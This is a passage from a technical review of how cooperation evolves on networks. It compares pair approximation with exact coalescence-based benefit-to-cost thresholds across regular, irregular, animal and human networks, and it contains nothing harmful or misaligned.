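If the network changes over time, even the neutral process is different. Suppose the four individuals on the path swap places at random before every time step. Each is then equally likely to be at an end or in the middle, so all reproductive values are 1/4 instead of 1/6 or 1/3. Any two individuals are equally likely to become neighbours, and all coalescence times between different individuals are 3. When a middle individual dies, its two neighbours compete, but their other contacts are drawn at random from the population and are no more likely to be cooperators for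 one than for the other. The benefit therefore cancels, and the threshold of 4 disappears. Solving the old equations for the average network would not have shown this, nor would averaging thresholds over arrangements, since every fixed arrangement of the path has a threshold of 4.

In general, a network may switch among several forms according to a rule of its own, and step 1 then has to keep track of the current form. Each node needs a separate reproductive value for each form, since a well-connected position is worth less if it is about to lose its links. Each pair also needs a separate coalescence time for each form, because the two walkers move through the network's past forms in reverse order. With L forms there are L times as many unknowns, and the payoffs in step 2 depend on the current links. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (Su, McAvoy and Plotkin, 2023) carries out this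 calculation and shows that switching can favour cooperation even if each of the networks would prevent it when fixed, which is the opposite of the effect of change on the shuffled path.

These calculations require the network to change independently of the strategies. If individuals cut their links to defectors, strategies affect who replaces whom even at δ = 0. This violates the assumption in McAvoy and Allen's expansion that replacement under neutral drift does not depend on who cooperates.

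## How accurate pair approximation is on regular networks

On a regular network, pair approximation describes the network only by its degree k. It assumes that the population is much larger than k and that the network has no short loops. Real populations may be small, and social networks and lattices contain many triangles and squares. Simulations soon showed that the b/c > k rule slightly underestimates the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs, and exact results later showed that the error on regular networks comes from population size alone.

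### The simulations of 2006

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule on five types of network with 100 and 500 individuals and degrees from 2 to 10. The regular types were rings on which everyone has k/2 neighbours on either side, flat lattices, and random regular networks. The other two were random networks and scale-free networks, in which a few individuals have very many neighbours. For these two types, k is the average degree. Each run started with one cooperator on a random node and continued until one strategy had taken over. Selection strength was 0.01, and each estimate of the fixation probability came from a million runs, with a new network every thousand runs. At N = 100, the sampling error is about 1% of the neutral value 1/N.

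The fit was good, but b/c > k looked necessary rather than sufficient, because cooperators often needed a b/c somewhat above k. The gap between the required b/c and k shrank when N rose from 100 to 500. It was largest on the two irregular types of network at k = 10. This did not surprise Ohtsuki and colleagues, since their derivation assumes equal degrees and N much larger than k. In the supplement, they also expected loops to cause some misfit.

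### The exact threshold on every regular network

Identity by descent gives the threshold k(N − 2)/(N − 2k) on symmetric networks. In *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, Chen proved that the same threshold holds on every connected regular network. Chen treats the game as a small disturbance of the voter model, in which individuals occasionally adopt a random neighbour's strategy. The voter model is the same as neutral drift under death-birth updating.

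The first-order effect of selection is again proportional to −c t₂ + b(t₃ − t₁), where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average coalescence times between the ends of one-, two- and three-step walks. Chen finds these times from the fact that, on a regular network, two walkers take as many steps to meet, on average, as one walker takes to reach a fixed target. A walker takes N steps on average to return to its starting node, so t₁ = N − 1 and t₂ = N − 2. The third time is t₃ = N + N/k − 3, because one in k two-step walks returns to the target, and the third step then leads away from it.

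Chen states the result for n cooperators on random nodes. With payoffs summed over neighbours, the fixation probability is

n/N + δ × n(N − n)/[2N(N − 1)] × [b(N − 2k) − ck(N − 2)].

The last bracket does not contain n, so the number of initial cooperators does not affect the threshold.

For a single cooperator, pair approximation replaces that bracket with (N − 1)(b − kc), which gives the benefit b and the cost kc the same weight, N − 1. The exact weights are N − 2k for the benefit and N − 2 for the cost, so almost all of the error is in the benefit term.

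The same comparison can be made in terms of neighbours. According to pair approximation, a cooperator has exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector it competes with for an empty node. Averaged over the whole neutral process, the exact number is

(N − 2k)/(N − 2).

This is 0.98 for k = 2 and 0.82 for k = 10 when N = 100, but only 0.5 for k = 3 and N = 10. Pair approximation assumes that neighbourhoods settle before the overall frequency of cooperators has changed much. But a lone cooperator has no cooperating neighbours, and in a small population much of the process takes place in such states.

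Chen's theorem also covers imitation updating, for which pair approximation gives k + 2:

| k | N | Death-birth | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | never | never |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | never |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 21 |
| 3 | 36 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 500 | 3.02 | 5.07 |
| 3 | pair approximation | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | never | never |
| 10 | 100 | 12.25 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 500 | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| 10 | pair approximation | 10 | 12 |

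The exact death-birth threshold always exceeds k, which is why b/c > k looked necessary but not sufficient in the simulations. The relative excess is 2(k − 1)/(N − 2k), which grows with k and shrinks roughly as 1/N. Keeping this error to at most 5% takes a network of about 86 individuals if k = 3 and 380 if k = 10. In the 2006 simulations, the error is within 5% for the larger population at every degree tested, but it is well above 5% for the smaller population at k = 10.

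The worst errors occur when N is 2k or less. If six individuals have three neighbours each, pair approximation predicts that cooperation succeeds once b/c exceeds 3, but in fact no benefit is large enough.

### Triangles and short loops

Loops violate the closure assumption of pair approximation, yet neither triangles nor squares affect the threshold.

The reason is that the threshold depends only on the meeting times for walks of one, two and three steps. Each additional step changes the average coalescence time by

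tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = N p(n) − 1,

where p(n) is the probability that an n-step walk ends where it began. To get from t₁ to t₃ we need only p(1) and p(2), which are 0 and 1/k with or without triangles. Triangles first matter in p(3), which affects walks of four steps or more.

Regular networks where each of 100 individuals has six neighbours can differ in their clustering coefficient, the share of a node's neighbour pairs that are themselves linked. It is 0.6 on a ring where everyone has three neighbours on either side, 0.4 on a triangular lattice, and about 0.04 on a random regular network. The death-birth threshold is 6.68 on all three, so on regular networks loops cannot explain any of the misfit in the threshold that Ohtsuki and colleagues observed.

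Loops distort other quantities that pair approximation predicts. If a single cooperator starts on a random node under neutral drift, two neighbours have different strategies for a total of N − 1 time steps on every regular network. For two randomly chosen individuals, the total depends on the network. Chen's results imply that it is about N(k − 1)/(k − 2) on large random regular networks, as pair approximation implies, but grows like N log N on a square lattice. With k = 4, pair approximation therefore predicts that neighbours differ two-thirds as often as random pairs. On a 100 by 100 square lattice they differ only about a third as often, and this proportion falls as the lattice grows.

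Clusters on a large square lattice are thus much more pronounced than pair approximation predicts. On the 100 by 100 lattice, the average cooperator has about 2.7 more cooperating neighbours than the average defector, compared with a prediction of 1.3. But most of these individuals live deep inside clusters and never compete with the other strategy. When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty node, both are at a border, and the cooperator has almost exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, as pair approximation predicts.

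Pair approximation also overestimates how fast strategies change. Strategies can change only along links between cooperators and defectors, and the lattice has about half as many of these as predicted, so selection and chance both act about half as fast. These two errors are equal, so they cancel in the fixation probability, but they would not cancel in an estimate of how long takeover lasts. The argument about three-step walks also does not carry over to games with non-additive payoffs.

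### Large populations, and how weak selection must be

Chen's theorem holds for each fixed network as δ tends to zero. The neglected terms are proportional to δ², with a constant that depends on the network, so the theorem does not establish how small δ must be, and δ could have to be smaller as N grows. Three other proofs address large populations, each for a different range of δ.

*Voter Model Perturbations and Reaction Diffusion Equations* (Cox, Durrett and Perkins, 2011) studies infinite lattices of three or more dimensions. Fixation in the usual sense is impossible there, because a single strategy would have to fill infinitely many nodes, so the paper uses a local version. If b/c > k and infinitely many cooperators are present at the start, any finite region eventually contains only cooperators and stays that way. If b/c < k, the same is true of defectors. On a lattice of d dimensions,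 k is 2d, so the threshold is 6 in three dimensions.

In three or more dimensions, two random walkers may never meet, and the probabilities that they never meet replace the coalescence times used for finite populations. If walkers who start as neighbours never meet with probability v, the probability is also v for walkers who start at the two ends of a two-step walk, and (1 + 1/k)v for a three-step walk. Substituting these values into the usual condition gives −cv + bv/k > 0, or b/c > k. The argument fails on the square lattice, where two walkers are certain to meet, so v is zero.

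A second proof covers δ of the order of 1/N, where selection and chance are equally important. It shows that the diffusion Chen derived for this range on large random regular networks also gives the correct fixation probabilities in the limit. Another theorem in the same paper addresses the gap left by the fixed-network result by showing that, on large regular networks, the sign of the first-order term correctly indicates whether selection raises or lowers the fixation probability for all δ up to the order of 1/N. The 2006 simulations are roughly in this range, since 0.01 is 1/N for 100 individuals and 5/N for 500.

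The third proof is that of the replicator equation, for δ much larger than 1/N but still much smaller than 1. In the donation game, the frequency x of cooperators then changes at a rate proportional to

(b/k − c) × x(1 − x).

Chen proved this for large networks in which links are equally strong in both directions and almost all nodes have the same two-step return probability. Random regular networks with k of 3 or more meet these conditions. On a large square lattice, however, lines of descent take so long to meet that the proof works only for values of δ too small for selection to have a visible effect.

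| Proof | Networks | Range of δ | Result for the donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules* | Every connected regular network | Tends to 0 for fixed N | Threshold k(N − 2)/(N − 2k) |
| Cox, Durrett and Perkins | Infinite lattices, three or more dimensions | Small, with N infinite | Threshold k |
| Chen, diffusion | Large random regular networks | Order of 1/N | Threshold k, with chance and selection balanced |
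| Chen, replicator equation | Many large networks, including random regular ones | Between 1/N and 1, far from both | Cooperators increase if b/c > k |

The exact finite formula is still the strongest support for the rule on the square lattice. It gives the result for every lattice size in the limit as δ approaches 0, but these proofs do not establish what happens on very large square lattices when δ is much greater than 1/N.

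### Separate networks for play and replacement

A second way to check pair approximation is to change the model and solve the new version by both methods. *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco, 2007) uses one network for the game and another for replacement, because people do not necessarily imitate the individuals they interact with. Each individual has h partners in the game and g neighbours who can fill its node, and l individuals belong to both groups.

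Strategies spread only along replacement links, so an individual's other game partners are no more similar to it than random members of the population. A cooperator competing for an empty node has on average l(g − 1)/g other neighbours who are also game partners. Each is more likely to cooperate than the corresponding neighbour of a defector, by 1/(g − 1). A cooperator thus has l/g more cooperating partners than its rival, and pays c for each of its h partners. Under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation if

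**b/c > hg/l**.

If the networks are identical, h = g = l = k and the rule is again b/c > k. The threshold is higher whenever the networks differ, and cooperation can never succeed if they have no links in common. Exchanging h and g does not change the threshold.

Allen and Nowak solved the same model with identity by descent, for pairs of networks that together look the same from every node and on which the order of a replacement step and a game step does not matter. The only information they need about the overlap is the probability that a replacement step followed by a game step leads back to the start. This probability is l/(gh), so the exact threshold is

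(N − 2)/[Nl/(gh) − 2],

which tends to hg/l as N grows.

Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco compared the prediction with simulations at δ = 0.1, using 3,000 random pairs of networks for each combination of h, g and l, with 5,000 runs on each pair. Plotted against c/b, the results followed the prediction except for a constant shift to lower values, of about 0.018 for N = 100 and 0.0035 for N = 500. Ohtsuki et al. concluded that the shift is proportional to 1/N and hardly depends on h, g and l, but did not derive it.

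The exact formula supplies the derivation. Written in terms of c/b, its threshold is lower than that of pair approximation by

2[1 − l/(gh)]/(N − 2).

For the combinations simulated, l/(gh) lies between 1/18 and 2/15, so the predicted shift is 0.0177 to 0.0193 for N = 100 and 0.0035 to 0.0038 for N = 500. The agreement is surprisingly close, given that random networks do not satisfy the symmetry conditions of Allen and Nowak's proof and that selection at δ = 0.1 is not especially weak.

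A small shift in c/b can mean a large shift in b/c. With h = g = 6 and l = 2, pair approximation gives a b/c threshold of 18, whereas the exact formula gives 27.6 for N = 100. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco wrote that b/c must be slightly larger than predicted in a finite population, which understates the difference here. Low overlap acts like a high degree, so for pair approximation to be accurate, hg/l must be small compared with N, not just h and g.

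### Self-interaction and reluctance to update

*The conflict between self-interaction and updating passivity in the evolution of cooperation* (Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki, 2023) also solves one model by both methods. Individuals on a square lattice with wrapped edges play partly against themselves, with weight w_I, so a cooperator gets back some of its own benefit. They also count their own fitness when they update, with weight w_R, which makes them reluctant to change.

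In the identity-by-descent calculation, the two weights act as links from a node to itself. A replacement step then stays in place with probability w_R and a game step with probability w_I. One step of each kind leads back to the start if both stay in place or if the second reverses the first, which has probability

p = w_R w_I + (1 − w_R)(1 − w_I)/k.

The exact threshold is

(b/c)\* = [N(1 + w_R) − 2]/[N(w_I + p) − 2].

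In the pair approximation, an individual that keeps its own strategy does not change any pair. The neighbourhoods therefore reach the same balance as before, only more slowly. The reluctance enters through the contest between the individual and its neighbours, and the result, written with the same p, is

(b/c)\* = (1 + w_R)/(w_I + p).

This is exactly what remains of the first formula when N tends to infinity. For k = 4 the two compare as follows:

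| w_I | w_R | N = 25 | N = 400 | N = 10,000 | Pair approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.41 | 4.06 | 4.002 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.39 | 3.56 | 3.522 | 3.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.50 | 3.03 | 3.001 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.88 | 4.58 | 4.524 | 4.522 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.75 | 4.04 | 4.002 | 4 |

Self-interaction helps cooperation and reluctance hinders it. If both weights are equal, self-interaction has the stronger effect and the threshold falls. If w_R is three times w_I, the threshold first rises and then falls (first, fourth and fifth rows). Pair approximation reproduces this reversal, although the lattice contains many four-node cycles.

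Imitation updating is a special case of the model. An individual that weighs its own fitness equally with that of each of its k neighbours has w_R = 1/(k + 1), and in the usual game w_I is 0. With these values, the pair approximation formula gives a threshold of k + 2, and the exact formula gives the finite-size threshold for imitation that Chen proved for all regular networks.

Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki also ran simulations, starting with about half the lattice cooperating. They used δ = 0.01 for the two smaller populations, averaging a million runs with 25 individuals and ten thousand runs with 400, and the results followed the exact formula closely. With 10,000 individuals they raised δ to 0.1 and recorded one run per point. One run can show which strategy selection favours, but it cannot distinguish 4.002 from 4, so at that size the evidence that the two methods agree comes from the algebra.

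## Networks whose members have unequal numbers of neighbours

On regular networks, the error that pair approximation makes in the death-birth threshold disappears as the population grows. When individuals have different numbers of neighbours, the error can remain however large the population is. Most real networks are like this, with a few well-connected individuals and many with only a few links. The exact threshold t₂/(t₃ − t₁) also holds on these networks, so we can check any approximation against it.

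### Where pair approximation breaks down

Pair approximation uses the same number, q_C|C, to describe the surroundings of every cooperator, although a cooperator on a hub and one at the edge of the network have very different neighbourhoods. It also counts the links between cooperators and defectors from both ends and sets p_C × q_D|C equal to p_D × q_C|D, which is valid only if cooperators and defectors have the same average degree. In a star with ten leaves and a single cooperator on the hub, every neighbour of the cooperator defects and the only neighbour of every defector cooperates, so the first product is 1/11 and the second is 10/11.

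The expected frequency of cooperators, p_C, also changes under neutral drift. When a single cooperator starts at the hub of the star, its descendants take over half the time, so p_C rises on average from 1/11 to 1/2. This trend does not shrink with δ, so it outweighs the effect of the game when selection is weak. Most nodes have few links, so when a mutant starts on a random node, its expected frequency usually falls. *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2009) reports simulations of neutral drift on scale-free networks in which a mutant's descendants usually die out unless the mutant starts on a hub or they soon reach one.

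Unequal degrees also affect the competition for an empty node, because the competitors are the dead individual's neighbours, and neighbours tend to have more links than average. A random link is ten times as likely to lead to a node with ten links as to a node with one. On a star with ten leaves, the mean degree is 1.82, but a random neighbour of a random individual has 9.18 links on average.

### Replacing k with an average

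The simplest way to extend the b/c > k rule to these networks is to replace k with the mean degree, as Ohtsuki and colleagues did when they compared the rule with their simulations on irregular networks. In *A condition for cooperation in a game on complex networks* (2011), Konno proposed using k_nn instead, the expected degree of a random neighbour of a random individual, which accounts for competitors' tendency to be well connected.

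Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, instead weighted each cooperator by its degree, so that the variable x in pair approximation is the cooperators' share of all link ends. This weighting by reproductive value, also used in the coalescence method, removes the false trend. Even without selection, a well-connected cooperator is more likely to take over, so comparing the fixation probability with 1/N makes sense only for a cooperator on a random node.

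If a cooperator loses c and gives b on each of its links, this method puts the threshold at the mean degree. It also shows that unequal degrees weaken selection, because x changes a lot whenever a hub switches strategy, which gives chance more influence. But the method still assumes that the neighbours of all cooperators are alike. Li and colleagues suggested that earlier simulations on scale-free networks had not matched the theory partly because they used too few runs. Their own simulations, with ten times as many runs, came closer to it.

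The coalescence method shows why the mean degree is a natural guess. In large networks without dominant nodes, the threshold is 1/p̄, where p̄ is an average of the probabilities p_i that a two-step walk from node i returns to i. Each p_i is the average of 1/k_j over the neighbours j of i. If we weight p_i only by reproductive value, k_i/K (where K is the sum of all degrees), then each node j contributes 1/k_j once for each of its k_j links, for a total of 1. The average p̄ would then be N/K, and the threshold would be K/N, the mean degree.

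The correct average also weights each node by its remeeting time r_i. If a node's neighbours have few links, a walker that leaves the node often returns on the next step. Such nodes have a large p_i but tend to have a short r_i, so they get less weight. This lowers p̄ and usually raises the threshold above the mean degree.

Four small networks show how far off both averages can be:

| Network | Mean degree | k_nn | Exact threshold |
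|---|---|---|---|
| Path of four nodes | 1.5 | 1.75 | 4 |
| Star with ten leaves | 1.82 | 9.18 | infinite |
| Two such stars, linked at their hubs | 1.91 | 10.17 | 2.67 |
| Star with ten leaves that are also linked in pairs | 2.73 | 5.64 | 15.1 |

These networks are extreme, so the errors say little about typical ones.

### The exact threshold on 1.3 million random networks

Allen and colleagues generated 1.3 million networks of 100 to 150 nodes from ten models, including purely random networks, small-world networks and networks that grow by linking newcomers to well-connected members. They calculated each threshold by solving the equations for the coalescence times, so the thresholds have no sampling error.

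The threshold was positive on 71% of the networks. On the rest, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. The 71% depends on the chosen mixture of models and densities, since cooperation becomes harder and eventually impossible as the mean degree rises.

Every positive threshold was above the mean degree, so replacing k with the mean degree gave a lower bound in this sample, but often a poor estimate. The other average, k_nn, was a reasonable approximation on many of the networks. However, networks with the same k_nn had widely different thresholds, so no formula that uses only k_nn can account for these differences.

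The survey does not directly test Li and colleagues' rule, because it averages payoffs over neighbours whereas they add them. Fu and colleagues also added payoffs. Their simulations, with 100 individuals and ten million runs per fixation probability, gave higher thresholds on scale-free networks than on random regular networks of the same mean degree. Too few runs are unlikely to explain the whole gap between simulations and the mean-degree rule.

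### All networks of up to seven nodes

Allen and colleagues also calculated the threshold for every connected network with up to seven nodes and links of equal strength:

| Nodes | Networks | Positive threshold | Infinite | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 112 | 43 | 4 | 65 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 | 3 | 450 |

The share of networks that can support cooperation rises from 17% at four nodes to 47% at seven. All the positive thresholds are again above the mean degree.

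Even a complete list of degrees does not determine the threshold. Two different trees of six nodes have the degrees 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. In both, three branches grow from one node. The threshold is 3.02 if the branches are one, two and two nodes long, and 3.11 if they are one, one and three nodes long. The threshold varies more among trees of six nodes that share only the mean degree of 1.67, from 2.84 on a path to infinity on a star.

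### Measuring neighbourhoods and following single nodes

Fu and colleagues kept the framework of pair approximation but measured the neighbourhoods by simulating neutral drift on the network. For each number i of cooperators, they recorded the average number of links between cooperators, between defectors and between the two types. When a defector's node becomes a cooperator's, for example, the number of links between cooperators rises by the number of cooperators around that node. The difference between the average numbers of these links at i + 1 and i therefore estimates how many cooperators compete for the vacancy. The average payoffs of the competitors follow from the same counts, and the formula for one-dimensional processes, used earlier for the cycle, then gives the fixation probability.

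One set of neutral simulations is enough for every two-strategy game on the network, because the game does not affect the counts at weak selection. The method's predictions were better than those of pair approximation on both random regular and scale-free networks of 100 individuals, but they became inaccurate at a lower selection strength on scale-free networks than on random regular ones. The method treats all populations with i cooperators as alike, whether or not the cooperators occupy the hubs.

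A more radical approach gives every node its own probability of holding a mutant. *Methods for approximating stochastic evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Overton, Broom and colleagues, 2019) develops several such approximations. The simplest has one equation per node and ignores correlations between nodes. It is exact under neutral drift, but with selection its fixation probabilities shrink towards zero as the population grows. Overton and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the result by the factor that makes it exact on a network where every node is linked to every other.

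They also wrote equations for pairs of nodes, which contain the probabilities of triplets. The closure of ordinary pair approximation failed badly when they used it for three nodes in a row. On every network in their comparison, it predicted that an advantageous mutant would take over with probability 1. They had more success with Kirkwood's closure, which comes from the physics of liquids:

P(i, j, k) ≈ P(i, j) P(j, k) P(i, k) / [P(i) P(j) P(k)].

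This closure includes the correlation between the outer two nodes even if they are not linked, so it needs equations for all pairs of nodes in the network.

The table compares these two methods with 10,000 simulation runs for each starting node. The mutant always has fitness 1.2, everyone else has fitness 1, and updating is birth-death:

| Network and starting node | One equation per node, rescaled | Pairs, Kirkwood's closure | Simulation |
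|---|---|---|---|
| Random regular, 50 nodes | 0.167 | 0.153 | 0.164 |
| Scale-free, 50 nodes, start at degree 2 | 0.233 | 0.391 | 0.284 |
| Scale-free, 50 nodes, start at degree 10 | 0.043 | 0.087 | 0.066 |
| Karate club, 34 people, start at degree 2 | 0.250 | 0.429 | 0.316 |
| Karate club, 34 people, start at degree 16 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| Star, 49 nodes, start on a leaf | 0.170 | 1.000 | 0.307 |
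| Square lattice, 49 nodes, start at degree 4 | 0.137 | 0.061 | 0.148 |

Both methods are within 7% of the simulation on the random regular network. On the scale-free network, the rescaled equations are 18% and 36% too low, while Kirkwood's closure is 38% and 32% too high. Extra equations therefore do not guarantee a better answer. Overton and colleagues suspect that the two possible end states, in which all nodes agree, create correlations across the whole network that no local closure can capture. The table does not show how well the methods would locate a threshold for cooperation, because these mutants have a constant advantage and updating is birth-death.

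### Animal and human networks

Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for three large networks of people:

| Network | Individuals | Mean degree | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives, friends and coworkers in the Framingham Heart Study, 1971 | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 |
| Facebook contacts | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
| Coauthors in general relativity and quantum cosmology | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

The mean degree is lower than the threshold by 18% for the Framingham network, 10% for Facebook and about 2% for the physicists. Population size explains little of the gap. A regular network with as many individuals and links as the Facebook network would have a threshold of about 44.6. The Framingham and physicist networks have the same mean degree, so the difference between their thresholds must come from how the links are arranged.

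Researchers have also applied the method to four animal populations: bottlenose dolphins, rhesus macaques, Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses. The outcome can depend on what counts as a link. If every recorded association between two zebras or two wild asses counts as a link of equal strength, the networks are so dense that they behave like well-mixed populations. If pairs that associate more often than chance predicts have links of strength 1 and all other pairs have very weak ones, the same populations can support cooperation. The method is exact for a given network, but the researcher has to decide which network describes the animals' behaviour.

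### What a few links can change

A star never supports cooperation under death-birth updating, but two large stars do if a single link joins them. The threshold is 5/2 if the link joins the two hubs, 3 if it joins a leaf of one star to the hub of the other, and 14/5 if it joins two leaves. For one large star whose leaves are linked in pairs, the threshold is 8.

The thresholds can even fall below the mean degree. Take m stars with n leaves each, and link every hub to every other hub. If n is very large, competition almost always stays inside a star, so most stars consist entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. Occasionally a hub dies and the hub of another star fills its place. There are two cases:

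- The dead hub belonged to a defecting star. A cooperating hub from another star has payoff b − c, because nearly all its neighbours are its own cooperating leaves. The defecting leaves that compete with it have payoff 0.
- The dead hub belonged to a cooperating star. A defecting hub from another star has payoff 0, while the cooperating leaves have b − c.

Cooperators are ahead by b − c in both cases, which adds 2(b − c) to the balance between stars gained and stars lost. The new hub must then win over the leaves. Under neutral drift it succeeds half the time. Inside a star all leaves receive the same help, so cooperators have only the disadvantage of the cost, which lowers the balance by c. The lone cooperator must also win its first star without any help from outside, which costs another 2c. Altogether,

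ρC/ρD = 1 + δ[(m − 1)(2b − 3c) − 2c],

so the threshold is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2), the formula that Allen and colleagues obtained from coalescence times. It is 5/2 for two stars, 2 for three and 7/4 for five, and it tends to 3/2 as the number of stars grows. The mean degree of these networks is 2. The survey of random networks found no threshold below the mean degree, but this example shows that the pattern is not a theorem.

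Meng and Masuda use perturbation theory to find the best link to add to a network without solving all the coalescence equations again for every possible link. In outline, suppose that the new link joins nodes i and j with a small strength ε. A random walker then behaves differently only on i and j, so the link changes only the equations for pairs that include one of them. If we write each coalescence time as its old value plus ε times a correction, the corrections satisfy the old equations with different constant terms, so we can reuse the work of solving the original system for every candidate link.

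The approach is most reliable for weak links. On the path of four nodes, adding a link of strength ε between the two ends changes the threshold from 4 to about 4 + 16ε. For ε = 0.1 this gives 5.6, while the exact value is 5.98. For a full link (ε = 1) it gives 20, but the path is then a ring of four nodes, where the threshold is infinite. Adding one link to a network with only three links disturbs it much more than adding one to a large network with many links per node.

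Changing the strength of existing links can also help cooperation. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, made the strength of each link proportional to 1/(k_i k_j), where k_i and k_j are the numbers of neighbours of the two individuals it connects. This strengthens links between poorly connected individuals and weakens links between hubs. To get an interpretable formula for the threshold, they treated each node separately but ignored correlations between neighbouring strategies in the neutral process. They compared the results with the exact thresholds of Allen and colleagues. The new strengths lowered thresholds substantially, and networks with unequal numbers of neighbours could then support cooperation better than regular ones. They tested the idea on 30,000 random networks and 13 real ones.

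On a path of four nodes, the rule gives the middle link half the strength of the two outer ones. With these strengths, the exact equations give a threshold of 2.25, down from 4, because each end node now forms a close pair with its neighbour.

### Averaged payoffs, summed payoffs and types of benefit

The choice between summed and averaged payoffs matters when degrees differ, because a hub with many cooperating neighbours earns far more if payoffs add up. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, also distinguish between costs and benefits that grow with the number of recipients and those that are fixed. Suppose that a cooperator has k_i neighbours, and that one of them has k_j neighbours:

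| Rule | Cooperator's total cost | Benefit to this neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged payoffs | c | b/k_j |
| Summed payoffs (benefit and cost per link) | k_i c | b |
| Shared benefit, fixed cost | c | b/k_i |
| Full benefit to each neighbour, fixed cost | c | b |

Blood donation can follow the third rule, since a fixed amount of blood must be divided among the recipients. Cleaning up a park follows the fourth, because one visitor's enjoyment does not reduce another's. If payoffs are summed and b > c, everybody is better off when all cooperate.

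The stars with linked hubs show the effect under death-birth updating. With summed payoffs, the hub of a cooperating star earns about n(b − c) instead of b − c. For large n this outweighs every other term, so the threshold of b/c for two linked stars falls from 5/2 to 1. If each cooperator has a fixed cost and divides the benefit among its neighbours, the hub earns about nb − c and the threshold is roughly 5/n. With 100 leaves per star the threshold is 0.05, so selection favours cooperation even if b is a tenth of c. In that case, once everybody cooperates, each hub gains about 9c and each of the 200 leaves loses almost c, so the population's total payoff is much lower than it was without cooperation.

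Li and colleagues predicted that the threshold for the shared benefit is the harmonic mean of the degrees. Since the harmonic mean is lower than the ordinary mean whenever degrees differ, unequal degrees should make this kind of cooperation easier. Their simulations on small-world, random and scale-free networks agreed well with the prediction. But the harmonic mean is also close to 1 on two large linked stars, where the exact threshold is close to 0, and on a single star, where cooperation can never succeed under death-birth updating.

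Whether payoffs are averaged or summed can also reverse the result for pairwise comparison. With averaged payoffs, selection never favours cooperation on a network without self-links. The condition is −c t₁ + b(t₂ − t₁) > 0, as for birth-death updating on isothermal networks, and t₂ is always t₁ − 1, so the left side is −c t₁ − b, which is negative. With summed payoffs, a cooperating hub can earn enough from its leaves to spread its strategy, and the threshold on a large star is 3.

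McAvoy and colleagues calculated the thresholds for a rich club, in which m central individuals are linked to everyone and the outsiders are linked only to the central individuals. As the number of outsiders grows, the threshold under pairwise comparison tends to 4m − 1 with summed payoffs, or 23 when m = 6. With a fixed cost, the threshold tends to zero whether or not the benefit is shared. Under death-birth updating, a rich club with at least two central individuals and many outsiders supports cooperation only if the benefit is shared.

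They also proved that, with summed payoffs, a positive threshold is always at least 1 under the three update rules they examined (death-birth, imitation and pairwise comparison), so selection never favours cooperation that lowers the population's total payoff. The cost rule affects the size of a threshold but not whether it is positive. A network that can support cooperation with summed payoffs can therefore also support it if each neighbour receives the full benefit at a fixed total cost. Under weak selection, only expected payoffs matter, so sharing a benefit equally among neighbours is equivalent to giving all of it to one randomly chosen neighbour.

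The differences are large in real networks too. On a coauthorship network of 379 scientists with imitation updating, McAvoy and colleagues found these thresholds:

| Rule | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Summed payoffs | 7.21 |
| Shared benefit, fixed cost | 2.57 |
| Full benefit to each neighbour, fixed cost | 0.85 |

At the threshold for the shared benefit, 75 of the 379 scientists would be worse off if everyone cooperated than if nobody did. The ratio b/c would have to be at least 34 for nobody to be worse off.

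One remedy is for cooperators to put part of the benefit into a pool that everybody shares equally. If a fraction θ of the benefit goes into the pool, the threshold rises by a factor of 1/(1 − θ). On a star of 100 individuals with b = 2 and c = 1, about half of the benefit must go into the pool before the leaves gain from universal cooperation, and pooling that much roughly doubles the threshold.

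## General two-strategy games and games played in groups

Almost every threshold so far belongs to the donation game, in which a gift is worth b whether or not the recipient cooperates too. Many games lack this property. Two hunters may catch a stag only if both take part, and a second volunteer may add nothing to what the first has already achieved. Write x = 1 for a cooperator and x = 0 for a defector. In a general two-strategy game, individual i then earns from its neighbour j

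P + (S − P)x_i + (T − P)x_j + (R − S − T + P)x_i x_j.

The last term is the extra effect of two cooperators meeting, which is zero in the donation game.

Selection depends on how a cooperator's payoff compares with its rival's, so the calculation multiplies the rival's payoff by the cooperator's own strategy. Without the last term, this requires only the probability that two individuals both cooperate. The last term requires the probability that an individual, its rival and the rival's neighbour all cooperate.

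### One third and one half

Ohtsuki and colleagues carried out their pair approximation for general payoffs. The balance of pairs stays the same, but the cooperators' advantage now depends on their frequency p. Under death-birth updating it is proportional to αp + β, with

α = (k + 1)(k − 2)(R − S − T + P),

β = (k + 1)R + (k² − k − 1)S − T − (k² − 1)P.

To find the fixation probability, the diffusion calculation adds up this advantage over all frequencies with weight 1 − p. Low frequencies count for more because the descendants of a single mutant must pass through them and often die out before reaching the high ones. The average frequency under this weighting is 1/3. Since αp + β is a straight line in p, ρC exceeds 1/N if cooperators have the advantage when they make up a third of the population, that is, if α + 3β > 0. Written out, the condition is

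**(k² + 2k + 1)R + (2k² − 2k − 1)S > (k² − k + 1)T + (2k² + k − 1)P.**

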